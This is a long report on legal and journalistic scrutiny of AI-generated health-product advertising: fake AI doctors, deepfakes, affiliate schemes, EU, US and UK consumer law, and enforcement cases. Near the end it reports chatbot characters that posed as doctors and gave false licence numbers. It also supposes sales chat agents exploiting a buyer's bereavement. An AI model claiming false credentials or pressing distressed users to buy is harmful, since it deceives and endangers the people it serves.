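The directive's rules on aggressive selling may suit her case better. They apply when a seller is aware of a misfortune grave enough to impair a buyer's judgement and exploits it. She has told the agent about the death, but perhaps no employee has read the chat, so a court would have to decide whether the company was "aware". It would be odd if a company could avoid liability because only its software had received the information.

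### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The rules are therefore unlikely to bind any seller before 2028.

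The proposal keeps age and credulity in the vulnerability test, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement or a frightening diagnosis could qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough.

A separate article would ban all traders from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, which could include a shop's chat agent. Another would stop sellers from targeting ads with profiles based on sensitive data, including health data. A seller couldn't use a profile that marks someone as having depression to target her with ads for mood supplements, but the ban might not cover a profile that marks her only as lonely.

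The Commission left this gap deliberately. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the Commission's consultation on the act had named ads that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" as a concern. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising omits it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

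In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposed Digital Fairness Act but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Four academics, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), are more cautious. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, they leave open whether the act would protect people well when they deal with AI agents.

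### Article 5 of the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made. The article also prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour.

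Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They cover a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can't defend itself simply by saying it meant no harm. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies.

Most sales of tea and nail clippers probably don't cause enough harm to fall under the ban. A host could meet the harm threshold by persuading an older man to replace his heart medicine with capsules, or by draining his savings over a year of friendly evening conversations. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity and duration matter. Lawful persuasion is outside the ban under the same guidelines.

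The guidelines don't count loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may still break the ban on manipulation. A lonely 75-year-old viewer can rely on age instead, while a lonely 40-year-old would have to show that the techniques themselves were manipulative or deceptive, which is harder if the host was merely kind.

### The American and British approaches

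The FTC's deception test helps vulnerable viewers only when a claim misleads them. Because the agency judges a targeted ad by how its intended audience would understand it, it could ask what an isolated 75-year-old would take from "this tea will look after you when I can't". The seller needs evidence if she would hear a health promise, but there may be no false claim to pursue if she would hear only affection.

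The FTC can also act against unfair practices that deceive nobody. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that buyers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that it is not outweighed by benefits to buyers or competition. A 1980 policy statement gives the example of undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer. It also says emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a case about an AI host would probably need evidence of lost money or damaged health.

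British law, as written, defines vulnerability more broadly than EU law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. A British court could therefore take bereavement or isolation into account without a reform like the EU's.

### Whether emotional selling is just advertising

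Advertisers have long appealed to emotion. Tea commercials feature grandmothers, insurers show young families, and few people expect a perfume ad to give reasons for buying. Adults know this and mostly discount it. Some viewers may get real comfort from Jianguo's videos and consider a packet of tea a fair price for it. A rule that stopped sellers from being warm to older people would also be rather insulting to them, since it would imply that they can't enjoy a story and still spend sensibly. On this view, the law should regulate false claims but not emotional appeals.

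The argument works well for an ad that everyone sees but is weaker for a seller that adapts to each person's distress. A tea commercial can't respond to the fact that a particular viewer buried her husband last week, but a chat agent can if she has just typed it, perhaps hoping for advice. It can address her grief directly, mention a sleep capsule at that moment, and try another approach if she hesitates. Relatives, competitors and regulators, who can all see the commercial, won't see the chat.

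A seller can adapt to a customer's distress without doing anything wrong. A good pharmacist who hears about a bereavement, for example, might suggest a doctor and sell nothing. It becomes wrong when the seller uses the distress to push harder for a sale instead of to give better advice. The studies of AI hosts don't test this, because Jianguo told every viewer the same stories and Luo's avatar appeared in a recording. An investigator could begin by asking a chat agent about the same sleep capsule many times, mentioning a recent bereavement in half of the chats, and comparing how hard it pushes for a sale.

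## Investigations of AI-made health and beauty ads

Journalists and fact-checkers have concentrated on recorded AI sales talk because anyone can save a social media video, while outsiders can rarely see what a chat agent tells a shopper. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, they have found invented doctors, altered footage of real professors and AI-generated grandmothers, many of them steering viewers towards supplements and other health products. Most investigations started with a complaint or a suspicious seller, so their findings are much better evidence of how the selling works than of how common it is.

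### Human sellers used the same tactics

Caixin's *How Livestreaming Snake-Oil Sellers Exploit Advertising Loopholes* (2024) describes a retired nurse in eastern China who became anxious about her health after tumour surgery. In 2022 she began following a livestream seller known as "Dr. Su", and later spent nearly 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) on his products. When her daughter had acute gastroenteritis, the nurse recommended an enzyme drink from a livestream seller instead of a visit to the doctor. Other sellers claimed that a powder let diabetics eat whatever they liked and that a fruit juice cured cancer.

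So medical titles, frightened buyers and remedies that replace treatment all predate AI hosts. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, an American trade body for supplement makers, similarly argues that AI made fake experts and illegal disease claims easier to produce but didn't create them (McEvoy, 2026, *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*). The council has an interest in blaming a few bad actors, but Caixin's reporting supports it on this point.

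### Ads, posts, deepfakes and invented people

News reports about "fake AI doctors" often mix paid advertising with ordinary posts. A platform earns money from a paid ad and can check it before anyone sees it. An unpaid post spreads through followers and the platform's recommendations, but it can still be advertising, because the person who posts it may earn a commission on sales.

The reports also mix deepfakes of real people with invented characters. If a video fakes a real professor, colleagues may notice, and the professor can confirm never having said the words. Nobody can do this for an invented doctor, so an investigator has to show that no one of that name practises medicine or that software made the picture.

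### A professor with "thermometer leg"

Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) began with a deepfake in an unpaid post. In August 2025 a colleague told David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health in Liverpool, that he was on TikTok. He had no account there. Someone had altered footage of him at a conference to make him seem to discuss "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom that makes women stick one leg out of bed to cool down.

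The fake professor then recommended a menopause probiotic from a US company, Wellness Nest. He said that women he worked with often slept more deeply and had fewer hot flushes within weeks. This statement claims both efficacy and expertise, but the real professor isn't a menopause expert. The video had more than 365,000 views, and one viewer commented, "Exactly what I'm going through."

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked through the account's other videos, eight of which showed the former head of Public Health England. It then searched for links to the Wellness Nest website and found apparent deepfakes on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. Several of the people shown confirmed that the videos were fake. A search like this works well for finding more videos that promote the same seller, but it provides little information about menopause videos in general. Full Fact didn't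 check whether the health claims were true.

Full Fact also couldn't establish who made the videos. Wellness Nest pays outsiders for sales that come through their links, and some of the links on the deepfake accounts seemed to contain referral codes. The company told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it, but didn't answer when asked whether the links belonged to its payment scheme or had led to sales.

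*Hirschhausen-Deepfakes* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that Watchlist Internet, a consumer-warning site, counted about 4,700 fakes in which the German doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen seems to recommend miracle cures. The ads kept appearing even after a court ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### Invented doctors with millions of followers

In January 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified more than two dozen accounts featuring synthetic doctors and other medical professionals. Together the accounts had over 8.5 million followers across five platforms. The best known, "Dr. John Valentine", had 1.3 million followers. It advised people to soak their feet in hydrogen peroxide before bed and claimed that "By morning, your entire immune system resets." The president of the Canadian Medical Association called the account's claims about hydrogen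 peroxide "misleading and disturbing".

Taylor Coffman, an actor who writes about health, heard about him from a relative. When she objected that the advice was nonsense, the relative, apparently convinced by the supposed doctor's scrubs, replied that "this is a doctor and you're not".

Free health advice, such as tips on foot baths, may earn little itself, but it can build an audience for later sales. In *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es identified 232 Facebook accounts in English and Spanish, with 81.5 million followers in total, that offered AI-made health advice and directed people to supplements, guides and books on other sites.

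Most of these accounts didn't claim to belong to a doctor, and some posed as grandparents or healers. About 36%, or 84 accounts, published videos with AI-generated doctors, but Maldita.es counted only 37 that posed as doctors. All 29 of those in Spanish published false or unsupported claims about illness, and about 12 made such claims about cancer.

Many of the cancer claims concerned food rather than the products on sale. One "Dr Alejandro Gómez" said that four fruits starve cancer cells and offered an ebook to anyone who commented "NATURAL". Someone called him "doctor" and thanked him for his advice. Another pair of accounts linked to a €29.59 supplement on Amazon, described as a product that "supports adaptability, energy and concentration". A regulator who read only a mild product page like that one could miss the much stronger claims that had won the buyer's trust.

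### Hair oil and invented before-and-after results

Most of the investigations concern supplements and medicines, but Media Matters, an American watchdog group, documented a beauty case on TikTok. An account named Holistic Health Finds showed an AI-generated influencer who said that batana oil increases hair growth, described using it, and asked viewers to buy it through a link. Media Matters notes that no research supports the claim. In the United States, the claim would probably also make the oil an unapproved drug.

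The same faces appeared elsewhere with new biographies, one as a doctor and another as the sister of the actor Zendaya's stunt double. Other accounts posted slideshows of invented stories about the beauty routines of glamorous people, with the product on the last slide.

Before-and-after pictures let a seller imply that a product works without saying so. One supplement ad shows an AI-generated woman on "Day 1" of taking beetroot and again on "Day 50". The telehealth company Medvi promoted weight-loss drugs with AI-made before-and-after pictures, according to AdExchanger's *When AI Efficiency Is A Red Flag; Partners Plus Partners*. When software generates both pictures, they aren't based on anyone's results, whereas a retouched photograph usually exaggerates a real person's.

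### Ads aimed at older women

The beetroot ad comes from a New York Times video of 21 July 2026, *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. Kaur reproduces the narration in *Your Wife Won’t Recognise You*. Reporters reviewed hundreds of ads and repeatedly found features such as American flags, tidy suburbs, and invented doctors with fake diplomas on the wall. In one ad, the speaker said an herbal supplement had helped people with stage 3 kidney disease more than medication did. Someone who believed that could stop taking a medicine that protects their kidneys.

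The Times calls all the videos ads, but the sample probably includes unpaid posts, because the Times also describes creators who earn commissions by sharing product links.

It says that the ads "appear to be targeting older women", a judgment that seems to be based on the ads' content. This is consistent with a separate investigation of paid ads in Spain, in which Maldita.es found that one group of sellers concentrated on women aged 45 to 54. A marketer of the supplement brand Rosabella has also said openly that "elderly health" is an extremely profitable category in the United States.

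An earlier Times article, which appears in The Star as *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), describes in detail how Josemaria Silvestrini sells Modern Antidote, a drink mix that costs just under $50 a jar. Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers, promotes the mix and warns them about "industrial waste" in the liver. In March her account didn't disclose that she was AI-generated, though Silvestrini said he was working to comply with New York's disclosure law before it took effect in June.

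Silvestrini also claims that the product affects microplastics in the body, and he plans to test this in a clinical study when he can afford one. American law requires sellers to have evidence before they make such a claim. His openness is unusual, but sellers who operate through anonymous companies may have no more evidence than he does.

### An antifungal pen and a network of health apps

In October 2026, Summers examined a single advertiser in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*, an article for the Australian fact-checking service AAP FactCheck. The company's page was running more than 200 paid ads on Meta's platforms, and dozens of its ads showed AI-generated medical professionals recommending a gel pen for nail fungus. One said ordinary creams and oils were ineffective, and another, "Dr L", said the pen was cheaper and worked better than rival products.

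A poster on the wall behind one of these men showed a four-toed foot with the title "ANOTOLMARY FOOT". Summers also used SynthID Detector, which checks for an invisible watermark in material from Google's AI tools, and it confirmed that Google AI had made or edited the videos. A negative result wouldn't prove that a video was made without AI, since the maker may have used another company's software. Spelling mistakes on posters will also become rarer as the software improves.

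The seller's website claimed more than 50,000 satisfied customers on the review site Trustpilot. Summers found two reviews there, both with one star. He also found no entry for the pen in Australia's register of therapeutic goods, where such products must normally be listed before sale. It took a watermark check to prove that the doctor was fake, but the missing register entry and the poor reviews gave buyers a better reason to avoid the pen.

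A month earlier, Driver's *Fake surgeons target those in pain with Facebook ads* reported that an international network of pages was selling a joint-pain device in New Zealand. The ads credited it to an Auckland surgeon who didn't exist. Presumably, the network can easily replace the surgeon with another local specialist when it moves to a new country.

The largest investigation appeared on 1 December 2026. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, reports that Indicator and six other newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 Meta ads for health apps, supplements and devices, obtained company records, and interviewed customers and former employees. They found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts, and traced the ads to the Lithuanian company Kilo grupė and businesses connected with it.

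Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* found that about eight in ten of the ads led to sites that looked like health news. Readers who clicked through to check an ad's claim would often have found more invented experts agreeing with it. For example, an ad headed "Cardiologist Warns" quoted a gynaecologist and led to an article, supposedly written by another doctor, in which an endocrinologist and a neurologist recommended a diet app. All four doctors were invented.

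The Kilo case also shows that advertisers can create fake doctors without AI. More than 3,000 ads quoted a "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", who was shown with at least 40 different faces. Many of the faces were AI-generated, but others came from stock photographs or pictures that the reporters couldn't verify. Some companies in the network used the names and images of real doctors without permission.

### How commissions reward copied claims

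Much of this selling uses affiliate marketing, in which a brand pays outsiders a commission for each sale they bring in. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how affiliates of Rosabella, which sells moringa and beetroot supplements, posted AI videos on TikTok with links to the product. A competitor is now suing Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands, over the videos.

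Commissions encourage people to make many videos cheaply and see which ones sell. The Times found a Chinese agency that said it made around 1,200 AI videos a day for about $10 each. Suppose an affiliate earns 20% on a $50 supplement, or $10 a sale. A hundred videos at the agency's price would cost $1,000. If 99 sell nothing and one sells 300 jars, the affiliate still makes a $2,000 profit.

For a seller, copying a script that already sells is safer than writing a new one. Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, said he took the script for a liver-cleansing video from another account and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the supplement. His version got 1.3 million views. Copying successful scripts resembles El and Zou's training on winning pitches, except that real buyers choose the winner. If a false claim helps a script sell, other sellers will copy it along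 with the rest of the script, and they need no medical knowledge to do so.

Affiliates can also choose who appears to be speaking. Chang advised anyone selling health products to a 50-year-old to "make your avatar 50 years old", because buyers relate to someone their own age. He added that people see older speakers as wiser. Zou and Huang's survey of older viewers also linked similarity with empathy. An affiliate can try another age, accent or profession for the price of a video, without finding and paying a new human presenter for each audience.

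The best-known earnings figures are the sellers' own boasts:

- Chang said that one video had made him $67,420.
- In another video he put his profit from AI influencers at $51,000 a month.
- Luca Washenko, Rosabella's founder, said the brand had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month.
- He also said that some creators had become millionaires by working with Rosabella.

Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Chang was attracting an audience to his videos about making money, and Washenko was recruiting creators. The view counts are easier to check, but they don't measure sales.

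The arrangement also lets a brand distance itself from what affiliates say. Rosabella told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts to promote its products, and later that it had no active affiliate programme. However, 404 Media found job listings connected to the brand for editors to produce ten AI videos a day from "preset scripts and styles". Wellness Nest, the company in the Full Fact case, says that its rules forbid exaggerated claims but that its small team can't monitor affiliates around the world. Silvestrini relies on more than three dozen independent creators, who post from what look like personal accounts.

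### What the platforms did

The University of Liverpool reported the fake videos of Taylor-Robinson to TikTok, which found no violation. After he and his children reported them too, TikTok agreed that they broke its rules but only limited their reach. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, more than six weeks after Taylor-Robinson first heard about the videos. TikTok blamed the delay on a moderation error.

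Google responded to Full Fact by labelling the videos on one YouTube account as "altered or synthetic content", but left the false recommendations online. Meta said that it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had reported. X hadn't replied when the article appeared.

TikTok told the Times it had been banning accounts for misleading health claims, and Meta said it labels AI-generated content. Both companies removed examples the reporters sent them. TikTok had labelled some of Rosabella's AI videos, but it had not labelled another, in which an older woman promised "age reversing secrets".

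Maldita.es, a partner in the Kilo investigation, reported 100 of the ads to Meta on the grounds that impersonating a health professional is a crime in Spain. Meta, which had been paid to show the ads, acted on only 22% of them, according to Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026). A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the record and sent Silverman links to the company's rules. Kilo responded before publication by withdrawing five products and announcing an audit of its marketing and new rules on synthetic content.

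Days later, the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little to protect users from fraudulent ads (Wannenmacher, 2026, *Facebook und Instagram zeigten laut EU milliardenfach Betrugswerbung*).

### From followers and views to harm

The investigators counted very different things, so their totals can't be added or ranked.

| Case | How the videos or ads spread | Speakers | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
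| Fake professor on TikTok | Unpaid post | Deepfake of a real person | 365,000 views of one video |
| "Dr. Valentine" and similar accounts | Mainly unpaid posts | Invented medical professionals | 8.5 million followers |
| Facebook health accounts | Mainly unpaid posts | Invented doctors, grandparents and healers | 81.5 million followers |
| New York Times review | Ads, probably with some unpaid posts | Mostly invented people | Hundreds of ads |
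| Antifungal pen | Paid ads | Invented medical professionals | More than 200 ads from one page |
| Kilo network | Paid ads | Invented experts and some real doctors' identities | Shown 443 million times in the EU |

Someone who follows ten of the Facebook accounts is counted ten times in the 81.5 million, and may never see most of the accounts' videos. The fruit video by "Dr Alejandro Gómez" had only about 19,000 views. The Kilo figure is the number of times Meta showed the ads, including repeat showings to the same person.

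None of these figures has a denominator, so they can't be used to estimate how common AI doctors are. For that, researchers would need a random sample of health ads, or volunteers who let them record everything in their feeds. Even then, they would miss some of the AI doctors. The Star's article cites a February 2026 study in which people overestimated their ability to recognise AI-generated faces, and reporters probably notice clumsy fakes most easily.

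Sales from the ads are just as uncertain, because Kilo's 2025 revenue of €404 million covers everything it sold, however it advertised. The reporters estimate that the ads in their sample cost between $4.5 million and $7.5 million, a few per cent of the €221.5 million the company spent on marketing that year. But the sample was incomplete, since just seven of the Facebook pages linked to Kilo had together run more than 135,000 ads.

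Some buyers were probably harmed. Pelley (2026), in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, reports Canadian physicians' warnings that deepfake ads cost patients money and put their health at risk. In *Deepfake‑Ärzte verkaufen erfundene Medikamente*, Wannenmacher (2026) summarizes the Canadian reporting and says that some people stopped real treatment. These are individual accounts, and nobody has used them to calculate a rate of harm.

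In February 2026 American health agencies linked Rosabella's moringa capsules to an outbreak of drug-resistant salmonella that put several people in hospital. The contamination would have been just as dangerous if a human had sold the capsules, but successful AI videos may have led more people to buy them. Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old with an autoimmune disease, bought them after seeing Facebook ads. She had no salmonella symptoms, but her other health problems got worse while she was taking the capsules. She told the Times that she couldn't say whether they were the cause.

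It is also unclear whether AI sellers make worse claims than human sellers, whose own claims are very unreliable. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an Australian study that found nutrition misinformation in 785 of 1,000 randomly sampled Instagram and TikTok posts by 100 influencers. One influencer recommended apricot seeds for cancer, although they don't work and can cause cyanide poisoning.

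The 78.5% figure can't be compared with the results for AI accounts, because Maldita.es searched for suspicious pages, while the Australian team judged individual posts on nutrition. For a fair comparison, researchers could draw random samples of AI and human videos about the same kinds of product and have experts judge written transcripts without knowing whether the speaker was AI or human. They would need to score invented credentials separately, because a video that presents an AI character as a doctor is misleading even if everything it says about the supplement is true.

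## Lawsuits and enforcement: who has been held responsible

A Beijing regulator imposed the clearest penalty for AI sales talk about a health product, fining a company 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) over a fake video of a television presenter promoting fish oil. In the United States, regulators have mostly pursued brands for false claims and fake reviews, which are unlawful whether or not AI produced them. The FTC has withdrawn an order against the maker of an AI writing tool. American courts disagree about when a platform can be held responsible for scam ads.

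### A rival sues over AI doctors

In February 2026 the supplement company Humann, the maker of SuperBeets, sued Ambrosia Brands, the owner of Rosabella. According to 404 Media, Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed or influenced hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads in which AI-generated doctors exaggerated the benefits of Rosabella's products. In one video from June 2025, a person in scrubs appears, and then a "doctor" in a white coat praises the products. Humann says that all or nearly all of these doctors are fictitious.

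Humann argues that false claims about one company's beetroot make the public trust other companies' beetroot less. It doesn't claim that anyone fell ill. Competitors usually bring such cases under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies, but not consumers, sue over false advertising. Plaintiffs don't have to prove intent, according to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten.

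Competitors' suits over health products have had mixed results. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, sued two telehealth companies over ads for their alternatives. Riley (2026) reports in *Novo Nordisk Advances Telehealth Co. Ozempic Ripoff Suit* that a judge in Washington state let the case against Invigor Medical continue. A New York judge dismissed the case against Zealthy, according to SDNY Blog.

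Ambrosia's defence is that other people made the videos. In court filings quoted by 404 Media, it argues that Humann has offered no plausible facts showing that Ambrosia caused or contributed to what they did. Humann answers that Ambrosia coached creators in a private Discord group and paid them commissions on sales. If the defence succeeds, the court may not have to decide whether the doctors were real or the beetroot claims were true.

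Some public evidence seems to favour Humann. Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, described himself in a recruitment video as one of the lead coaches in the brand's Discord group. At a meetup he gave a Rolex to Harry Chang, the creator who had published tutorials on AI influencers. But coaching people to make AI videos doesn't necessarily mean telling them to invent doctors or cures, so the messages in the Discord group could be more important evidence than the gift. 404 Media reported no ruling on the defence and said it was unclear whether a competitor could win such a case.

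### When a brand answers for its affiliates

An affiliate who posts a false ad can also be liable for it. In 2011 the FTC sued ten operators of fake news websites that promoted acai berry weight-loss products. But suing affiliates one at a time is slow, and a new account can replace a banned one within hours. Many affiliates are anonymous or live abroad, and most have less money than the brand.

Under a 2016 appeals court decision, *FTC v. LeadClick Media*, companies can be held liable for deceptive advertising by their affiliates. LeadClick ran a network of affiliates, some of whom advertised diet products on fake news sites. The court held that a company is liable if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control the deceptive content. A brand that approves scripts and can expel creators probably has that authority. A brand that only pays commissions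 through TikTok has a better defense, at least until it learns what its affiliates are saying.

Private plaintiffs have also sued brands over their affiliates' conduct. In March 2026, a class action accused the telehealth company Medvi of using affiliates to send deceptive spam. According to Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*, the complaint alleges more than 100,000 emails a year to class members and seeks $1,000 per email. That would total more than $100 million a year, which gives brands a strong reason to check what their affiliates send.

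### TruHeight and NextMed

In April 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which marketed supplements as making children and teenagers taller. The company had advertised its product as "The Only Supplement Clinically Proven to Help Height Growth", based on a single study that it had sponsored. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC objected that the study followed 32 participants for six months, lacked proper randomisation, didn't control for sleep or diet, and tested only one of the company's products. Children grow anyway, so a study without a sound comparison group can't show that a supplement made them grow faster.

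The FTC also alleges that employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews in customers' names, including one about a child who had grown twelve inches in six months. It says fake profiles run by bots posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC doesn't say what software wrote the comments, so the case is only weak evidence about generative AI. But it shows that the 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials can apply to this conduct.

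The proposed order includes a $4 million judgment against the company and its two owners, partly suspended because they can't pay the full amount. The order would also require them to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for any future health claim about the products it covers.

The other case, from July 2025, was against NextMed, a weight-loss service that sold memberships giving access to doctors who could prescribe GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy. NextMed advertised that members lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight, but kept no record of members' weights. Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* adds that the company used before-and-after photos of people who had never taken the drugs, and testimonials by employees and relatives. The article describes no use of AI. The company and its principals agreed to pay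 $150,000, and the order became final in December 2025, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026).

The NextMed order requires "competent and reliable evidence" about typical weight loss but omits the word "scientific". Any type of evidence is acceptable if qualified people gathered it objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The law firm Kelley Drye sees this as a possible return to a more flexible standard after the FTC's 2022 guidance, which generally calls for clinical trials.

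That may be reading too much into one order. NextMed made a claim about how much weight its own members had lost, which good records could prove without a clinical trial. TruHeight claimed that a product caused growth, and its later order uses the stricter wording. The commissioners took no final position on whether a single company-sponsored study could ever be enough, which still leaves sellers some room.

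### The FDA's letter to Medvi

Medvi used many invented doctors to advertise weight-loss drugs. In April 2026, a search of Meta's ad library returned more than 5,000 active ads that mentioned the company. Many came from pages under the names of doctors who don't seem to exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Medvi disclosed on its website that people in its ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors", but few people who see a Facebook ad would read that notice.

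But the FDA's warning letter to Medvi, sent on 20 February 2026, was about other violations, which a human copywriter could also have committed. According to Techdirt, which is scathing about the company but quotes from the letter, the FDA said that Medvi's marketing falsely implied approval of its compounded drugs. Pharmacies mix such drugs themselves, and the FDA doesn't approve them. The FDA also said that pictures of vials carrying the Medvi name suggested that Medvi had made the drugs. The legal ground was misbranding, which covers false or misleading promotion of a compounded drug.

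Medvi's founder, Matthew Gallagher, replied that the FDA's warning letter was about an affiliate with a nearly identical name. The FDA had addressed it to MEDVi LLC, his company's name. The agency threatened seizure or a court order if Medvi didn't deal with the alleged violations, but a warning letter is an accusation, and neither a court nor the FDA had made a final decision on it.

Medvi was one of 30 telehealth companies that received letters that day. According to the American Med Spa Association's *FDA Targets Telehealth Compounded GLP-1 Marketing in New Warning Letters* (2026), the common complaints were claims of "sameness" with approved drugs and branding that hid who had made the product.

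### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

Rytr sells an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, among many other things. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025) explains that the FTC was concerned that the reviews could look authentic without reflecting any customer's experience. Rytr settled without admitting liability and agreed to stop offering AI services that generate reviews or testimonials.

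A year later, in December 2025, the FTC cancelled the settlement. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr had created false marketing itself, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint showed no likely injury and gave too little weight to the tool's benefits. The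 FTC said the original theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

Unlike a pencil, the tool can invent a customer's experience, which weakens the comparison between them. If a seller types "face cream, five stars" and the tool returns a story about redness that vanished in days, the tool has supplied the false details. The company also had usage records, and it is hard to think of many honest reasons for one account to produce thousands of reviews.

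The FTC was right, though, that the original order was broad, because it banned a whole category of writing, including help for customers with something true to say. A narrower order could have required Rytr to limit the tool to details the user supplied and to investigate accounts with extreme output. No court has ruled on either position, because Rytr consented both times. The decision was also partly political, and a later commission could see things differently. A White House plan had directed the FTC to look for orders that burden AI, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from the original case.

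Even under the 2025 order, a toolmaker can be liable if it has reason to know what its customers are doing. A general video-editing tool is probably safe, but a service that markets ready-made "dermatologist recommends" scripts to supplement sellers is in a much weaker position because it writes the deceptive material and can guess how it will be used.

The argument about neutral tools is even weaker when a company's own AI talks directly to the public. Pennsylvania sued the role-playing service Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that posed as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) then tested characters on five other services, and each gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. These characters weren't selling anything, but an AI host that claimed to be a pharmacist would raise the same question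 about who is responsible for the claim.

### Platforms that help to write the ad

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents American courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people post. It doesn't protect a platform that is even partly responsible for creating the content. That exception is much more important now that platforms offer advertisers generative AI tools that write and illustrate ads.

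Section 230 may protect a platform that spreads a fraudulent ad but not one whose AI tool helps create it. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings that Judge Richard Seeborg issued on 24 March 2026 in lawsuits against Meta over investment scams. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent ads, and Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had also generated text and images for the ads. Seeborg refused to dismiss that case, reasoning that Meta had created the new language, even though the scammers had inspired it.

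The same reasoning could apply to a joint supplement. If an advertiser entered the product's name and a few words about staying active, and the platform's tool added "Wake up without knee pain," the platform would have written an efficacy claim that the advertiser never typed. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Rytr decision, in which the FTC treated generated reviews as the customers' responsibility.

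Baran and colleagues point out that whether a platform is the "creator" of a false ad can affect what a plaintiff has to prove. To hold a platform liable for helping with someone else's ad, a plaintiff would have to prove that it knew about the deception, but a competitor suing under the Lanham Act might not need to prove knowledge if the platform created the ad itself.

Meta told the court that its ad review was automated, so no employee had taken the quick look that would have raised suspicion. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman thinks the judge passed too lightly over the hard question of when a company knows about the contents of an ad that only its software has reviewed. Requiring a human to check every ad would be extremely expensive, but if software review could never give a company knowledge, platforms would have a reason to remove people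 from the process.

In June, Seeborg nevertheless dismissed the Bouck case because a federal statute blocks most state-law class actions over false statements about securities. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July. The statute doesn't cover supplements, so a buyer of useless capsules could use the March reasoning without facing the same obstacle. Other courts don't have to follow that reasoning, however, and Seeborg had only assumed that the allegations about the AI tool were true.

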